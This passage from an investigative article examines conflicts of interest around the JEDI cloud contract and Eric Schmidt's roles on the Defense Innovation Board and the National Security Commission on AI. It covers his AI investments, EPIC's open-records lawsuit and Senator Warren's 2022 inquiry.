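The most serious case involved Deap Ubhi, who had worked for Amazon before joining Lynch's unit, where he researched the cloud market for what became JEDI. He agreed to return to Amazon on 3 October 2017, then attended five of the Pentagon's eight meetings with cloud companies. When he recused himself on 31 October, he gave the false reason that Amazon might buy a business he owned. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that he had lied three times to Amazon and Pentagon officials and had broken ethics rules,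 but that his brief early work did not affect the award two years later.

Tony DeMartino, a senior aide to the deputy secretary, had been a consultant for Amazon. Bandler and colleagues cited emails showing that he took part in cloud matters after being warned to consult ethics lawyers first. A contracting officer described his role as "ministerial and perfunctory", and the inspector general did not substantiate the allegations against him.

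The court ruled against Oracle in July 2019. The judge wrote that the alleged conflicts were "certainly sufficient to raise eyebrows", but accepted the contracting officer's conclusion that they had not given Amazon a competitive advantage. Oracle had also admitted that it could not meet a minimum requirement, so it would have lost even if the procurement was flawed. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2020.

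Oracle did not challenge Schmidt's conduct, and he was not among the seven current and former officials the inspector general investigated. The board was only a minor part of the investigation. Marcuse was a witness to the West Coast tour. The investigators also found an April 2017 email in which Sally Donnelly, an adviser to Mattis, listed Bezos's place on the Defense Innovation Board among the reasons for Mattis to meet him, although Bezos had never been sworn in. That suggests a seat on the board could help a chief executive reach the secretary of defense, regardless of what the board advised.

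The inspector general conducted more than 80 interviews and examined about 31 gigabytes of email, but Schmidt was not a subject of the investigation, so it neither cleared nor implicated him. Oracle had a large part in determining who the subjects were. Its letters to the inspector general in 2019 named six of the seven officials, and Bandler and colleagues noted that much of what the press had learned about JEDI came from investigations by Oracle and its lawyers. The emails they uncovered are still good evidence, even though a losing bidder sought them out. But Google had left the competition five months before Oracle sent its first letter, in March 2019, so Oracle had little to gain from investigating Google's ties to the Pentagon.

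## The AI commission and Schmidt's investments

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, two months before Google withdrew from JEDI. Schmidt chaired it until it closed in October 2021. Most of the questions about him at the Defense Innovation Board had concerned his Alphabet shares, but at the commission they also concerned his stakes in much smaller AI companies. A single government contract could matter far more to those companies than to Alphabet.

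### From the board to the commission

The Secretary of Defense appointed two of the commission's 15 members and the Secretary of Commerce appointed one, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Leaders from both parties on six congressional committees chose the rest. The members elected Schmidt chairman. His vice chairman, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defense, one of the two officials the board had originally advised. Schmidt chaired both the commission and the board for about a year and a half, until he left the board in September 2020.

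Gilman Louie was also a consultant to the board and then a member of the commission, according to *Eric Schmidt’s Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that studies technology companies. Louie, a venture capitalist, had been the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, the investment fund backed by the CIA. In 2019, as part of his work for the board, he wrote a paper on 5G networks with Milo Medin, a Google vice president. They warned that the United States might fall behind China because the best radio frequencies were not available for commercial use. Schmidt and Google have both argued that the Pentagon should let private companies use some of the frequencies it reserves for the military. Alphabet stood to gain from 5G, as did every phone company in the country.

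In its advice on how agencies should develop and use AI responsibly, the commission also drew on the ethical principles for military AI that the board had approved in October 2019.

Schmidt was not the only commissioner with a commercial interest in the commission's advice. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) points out that executives from Google, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft also sat on the commission. Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that sued the commission. The presence of so many rivals made it harder to recommend something that favored Google, especially as Amazon and Oracle were then on opposite sides of the JEDI dispute, but it did not discourage recommendations that would help all of them, such as spending more on AI.

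### Writing for Congress

Neither the board nor the commission could force anyone to act. The board advised a secretary of defense who could ignore it. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the commission could not make binding decisions and found no sign that it could compel testimony. But the law required the commission to report to the president and Congress, with recommendations for both. It also drafted bill text, and Congress enacted some of it word for word. The board's advice on cloud computing, by contrast, had passed through several officials who could change it before anyone turned it into a contract.

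In its final report, on 1 March 2021, the commission called for doubling federal spending on AI research and development to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. It added, "If anything, this report underplays the investments America will need to make." Warren later quoted this sentence to the Secretary of Defense.

It is difficult to say how much of this money the commission obtained. In September 2021 it announced that its work had inspired "hundreds of bills", some of them already law, but most bills in Congress fail, and some of these might have existed anyway. Schmidt said that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion", but that is his own estimate, and many people shape a large spending bill.

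Warren cited a much smaller sum, $75 million for carrying out the commission's recommendations. The figure came from the Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill, as described in a July 2022 committee report. It was a proposal, and the defense policy act only authorizes spending, which Congress must fund through separate legislation. The $75 million is good evidence that senators took the commission seriously, but it does not show that any company received money.

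Winters also argued that the commission had asked for large sums to develop AI while making no specific recommendations to protect people from its harms. EPIC had told the commission, in comments on the draft report, that the government needed binding limits on AI before the technology got ahead of it. These criticisms fit the theory that a commission full of technology executives would see AI mainly as something to buy. But Congress had asked the commission to consider how to advance AI for national security, and many people with no AI investments agreed with Schmidt that the United States had to keep up with China.

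### Beacon, Rebellion Defense and Duality

About five months after he joined the commission, Schmidt invested in Beacon, a startup that uses AI in supply chain software for companies that manage freight. He reported the investment to the government, but the public learned of its connection to his work on the commission only in October 2022, when Eamon Javers of CNBC wrote about it.

CNBC counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and entities linked to him. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* relayed another count of at least 57, made by his own venture capital funds and others in which he had a stake. Warren, relying on the news site Protocol, wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. These totals show how widely he was invested, but they are a poor measure of what he personally stood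 to gain because they include other people's money. Some of the funds may also have made their decisions without him.

The more serious allegations involve companies that sold to the military. Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt's venture capital firm, invested in Duality Technologies, which makes software for analyzing encrypted data. While Schmidt chaired the commission, Duality won contracts from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's main funder of experimental research. Innovation Endeavors also backed Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military. Chris Lynch, who had argued for a single JEDI supplier while at the Pentagon, co-founded Rebellion. Winters described Schmidt himself as an early and substantial investor in the company.

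Warren wrote that the Air Force had selected Rebellion "to receive up to $950 million in contracts" for its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. The figure is real but misleading on its own, because the contracts only gave companies the right to compete for future orders. AFCEA's *Air Force Selects Firms for $950 Million JADC2 Capability Effort*, which reprints the contract notice, lists Rebellion among 24 companies that had "collectively been awarded" contracts with a $950 million ceiling.

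Accounts differ on whether the companies shared this ceiling. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force awards ABMS contracts to another 24 vendors* reported a ceiling of $950 million each and a guaranteed minimum of $1,000. The U.S. Air Force's *ABMS signs more companies post onramp*, a statement on an earlier round, likewise gave a range of $1,000 to $950 million for each vendor. But Redwire, another of the companies selected, announced that all of them shared the ceiling and that none was guaranteed any orders. The descriptions are compatible if the companies shared one $950 million pool that a single company could in theory have used up.

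Rebellion was never likely to receive anything close to $950 million. By November 2020, 93 companies held these contracts. If each had expected to receive $950 million, the total would have been about $88 billion, but the Air Force had requested $3.3 billion for the entire program. The number of companies eventually rose to nearly 250, according to Inside Defense. An equal split of one $950 million pool would have given each of them about $4 million. The relevant amount for the conflict-of-interest question is what the Air Force actually ordered from Rebellion, which cannot be inferred from the ceiling.

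The timing also weakens the connection to Schmidt's advisory work. The Air Force announced Rebellion's contract on 4 November 2020, seven weeks after he left the board. It had invited proposals in February, however, when he was still chairman. He still chaired the commission in November, but it did not award Air Force contracts. The notice described the awards as the result of "fair and open competition", and Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise won places in the same round. There is no public evidence that Schmidt spoke to anyone at the Air Force about Rebellion.

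If Schmidt had advised on the contract, he would have needed a waiver or an exemption, as he would have for advice on the JEDI bidders. The commission's call to double national spending on AI research was much closer to broad policy, though he had stakes in dozens of companies that might benefit.

CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rules, and his spokesperson said he had fully complied with them. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that Schmidt's position was a conflict of interest, though a legal one. Shaub was criticizing what the rules allow, so his view doesn't contradict the spokesperson's statement.

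In its final report, the commission proposed an investment consortium for new technology, modeled on In-Q-Tel. In late 2021, several of Schmidt's associates formed America's Frontier Fund, which planned to invest public and private money in areas such as AI and microelectronics. Louie became its chief executive. The Tech Transparency Project found a draft press release on the fund's website that named Schmidt among its directors and main funders. The fund soon removed the draft, and its published list of directors did not include him. The Tech Transparency Project worried that he could use the fund to steer public money to startups he already owned part of, but in May 2022 it could not establish how much public money the fund would have or where that money would come from.

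### EPIC's lawsuit and the 38-page disclosure

The commission at first worked largely in secret. In February 2019 EPIC asked the Pentagon for records of its work, and in September it asked the commission itself. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, without publishing notices, agendas or minutes. EPIC sued on 27 September 2019. Its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied on both the Freedom of Information Act, under which agencies must release existing records on request, and FACA's rules on open meetings and records. Schmidt, as the commission's chairman, was a defendant in the FACA claims.

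The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge McFadden rejected this on 3 December 2019. Congress had called the commission an "establishment in the executive branch", which is almost exactly how the Act defines an agency. In the same law, Congress had also created a cybersecurity commission and expressly exempted it, so McFadden concluded that Congress could have exempted the AI commission too and had chosen not to.

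The government then argued that the FACA claims failed because the commission, having been ruled an agency, could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this argument too, on 1 June 2020. He compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because it had to disclose its past records on request and open its future meetings. He dismissed some of EPIC's other claims, which relied on a narrower definition of an agency.

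The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). By then it had existed for nearly two years and was about seven months from its final report. It had released thousands of pages of records since January. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the parties settled the remaining dispute over records a year later.

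EPIC did not obtain Schmidt's financial disclosure. The government withheld all 38 pages, as is normal for a confidential form. The disclosure was far longer than those of the other commissioners, which suggests that he had many holdings but does not show how much they were worth. Winters used other sources to publish a partial list of Schmidt's interests, including the AI company Abacus.AI and a 20 percent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. He compiled the list in April 2022, after the commission had closed, and did not say when Schmidt had acquired each interest.

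Schmidt reported his investments to government ethics officials, as the rules required, but the public could not compare them with the commission's recommendations while the commission was still making them. Nor could the public find out whether an ethics official had told him to recuse himself from any matter. EPIC's lawsuit was about open meetings and records, so the judge did not consider whether Schmidt had a conflict of interest.

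### Money and meetings in China

Schmidt's warnings about China were central to the commission's case for spending more. In 2019, while he was chairman, a charitable foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife invested nearly $17 million in a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, published in April 2024, traced the investment through tax filings. The commission's final report later called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and presented it as an example of what the West was competing against.

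The Chinese investment is awkward for Schmidt, but it raises a different problem from his American investments. An investor in Chinese AI companies has no obvious reason to urge Washington to outspend them, and any profits would have gone to the foundation. The investment casts some doubt on how dangerous he thought the Chinese industry was, although he might reply that a foundation can hold a small position in a fund without endorsing everything the fund buys.

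The group's other finding concerns the use of government staff. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic initiative, emailed the commission's staff to ask whom Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" during a trip to China that November. A research director at the commission replied that they would be "happy to help out". Special government employees may not ask subordinates to spend official time on personal business, so this could have broken the ethics rules. But the emails do not show what help the staff gave. The Schmidt Futures employee later assigned several tasks, including a one-page summary of interesting companies in Beijing, to people whose names the government blacked out and who may have worked for Schmidt privately. On the trip Schmidt met investors in Chinese AI companies and a former deputy foreign minister. These meetings could have been useful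 to the commission as well as to him. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the group's request for comment.

### After the commission closed

Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Work and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, helped found it, and it hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff. The foundation that had invested in the Hillhouse fund paid for the project. *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Schmidt was still its chairman in June 2025, when it held a large AI exhibition in Washington.

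Moving the work to a private organization removed the legal basis for most of the earlier complaints. Its members are not government employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to their advice, and the organization does not have to hold the open meetings that EPIC had won in court. Officials can treat the project like any other Washington think tank with a rich founder. But many of the same people were involved, and they still had the reputation and contacts they had gained in government.

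On 13 December 2022, Elizabeth Warren raised the conflict-of-interest question in a letter to Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense. She drew on reporting by CNBC and Protocol and earlier accounts of Laster's objections and Project Maven. She wrote that the lack of public disclosure made the advisory boards look like "yet another tool for influence-peddling and profiteering". She asked ten questions and requested answers by 17 January 2023.

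Warren asked, among other things, whether Schmidt had received any waivers, whether the Pentagon knew about Beacon and about Innovation Endeavors' stakes in military contractors, and whether it had told any adviser to sell an investment or stay out of a meeting. She also cited a Pentagon ethics guide under which members of its advisory committees must sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that affect the interests they disclose. If Schmidt signed one for the board, it would show which of his holdings the Pentagon's lawyers had considered a problem.

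Austin may not have been the right person to ask about the commission. Warren held him responsible for the ethics of both bodies, but McFadden had pointed out in 2019 that the commission was not part of the Defense Department, although it received $10 million of the department's money. The Pentagon should have had the board's ethics records but might not have had the commission's, including any advice commission officials gave Schmidt about Beacon.

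Warren also asked what had come of a review that Austin ordered in January 2021. Austin had suspended dozens of advisory boards and dismissed hundreds of their members while the Pentagon decided which boards it needed, according to her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022). The review was not aimed at Schmidt, who had left the board four months earlier. Warren proposed a bill that would make agencies publish ethics and recusal information for advisory committee members and hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff. It would probably have exposed the Beacon question while Schmidt was still in office, if an ethics official had told him to recuse himself over it.

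Schmidt has since moved further into the arms business. In 2026, Perennial Autonomy, a drone maker he backs, won Pentagon contracts. By then he had been off the board for more than five years and the commission no longer existed, so neither post could have given him a say in those awards.
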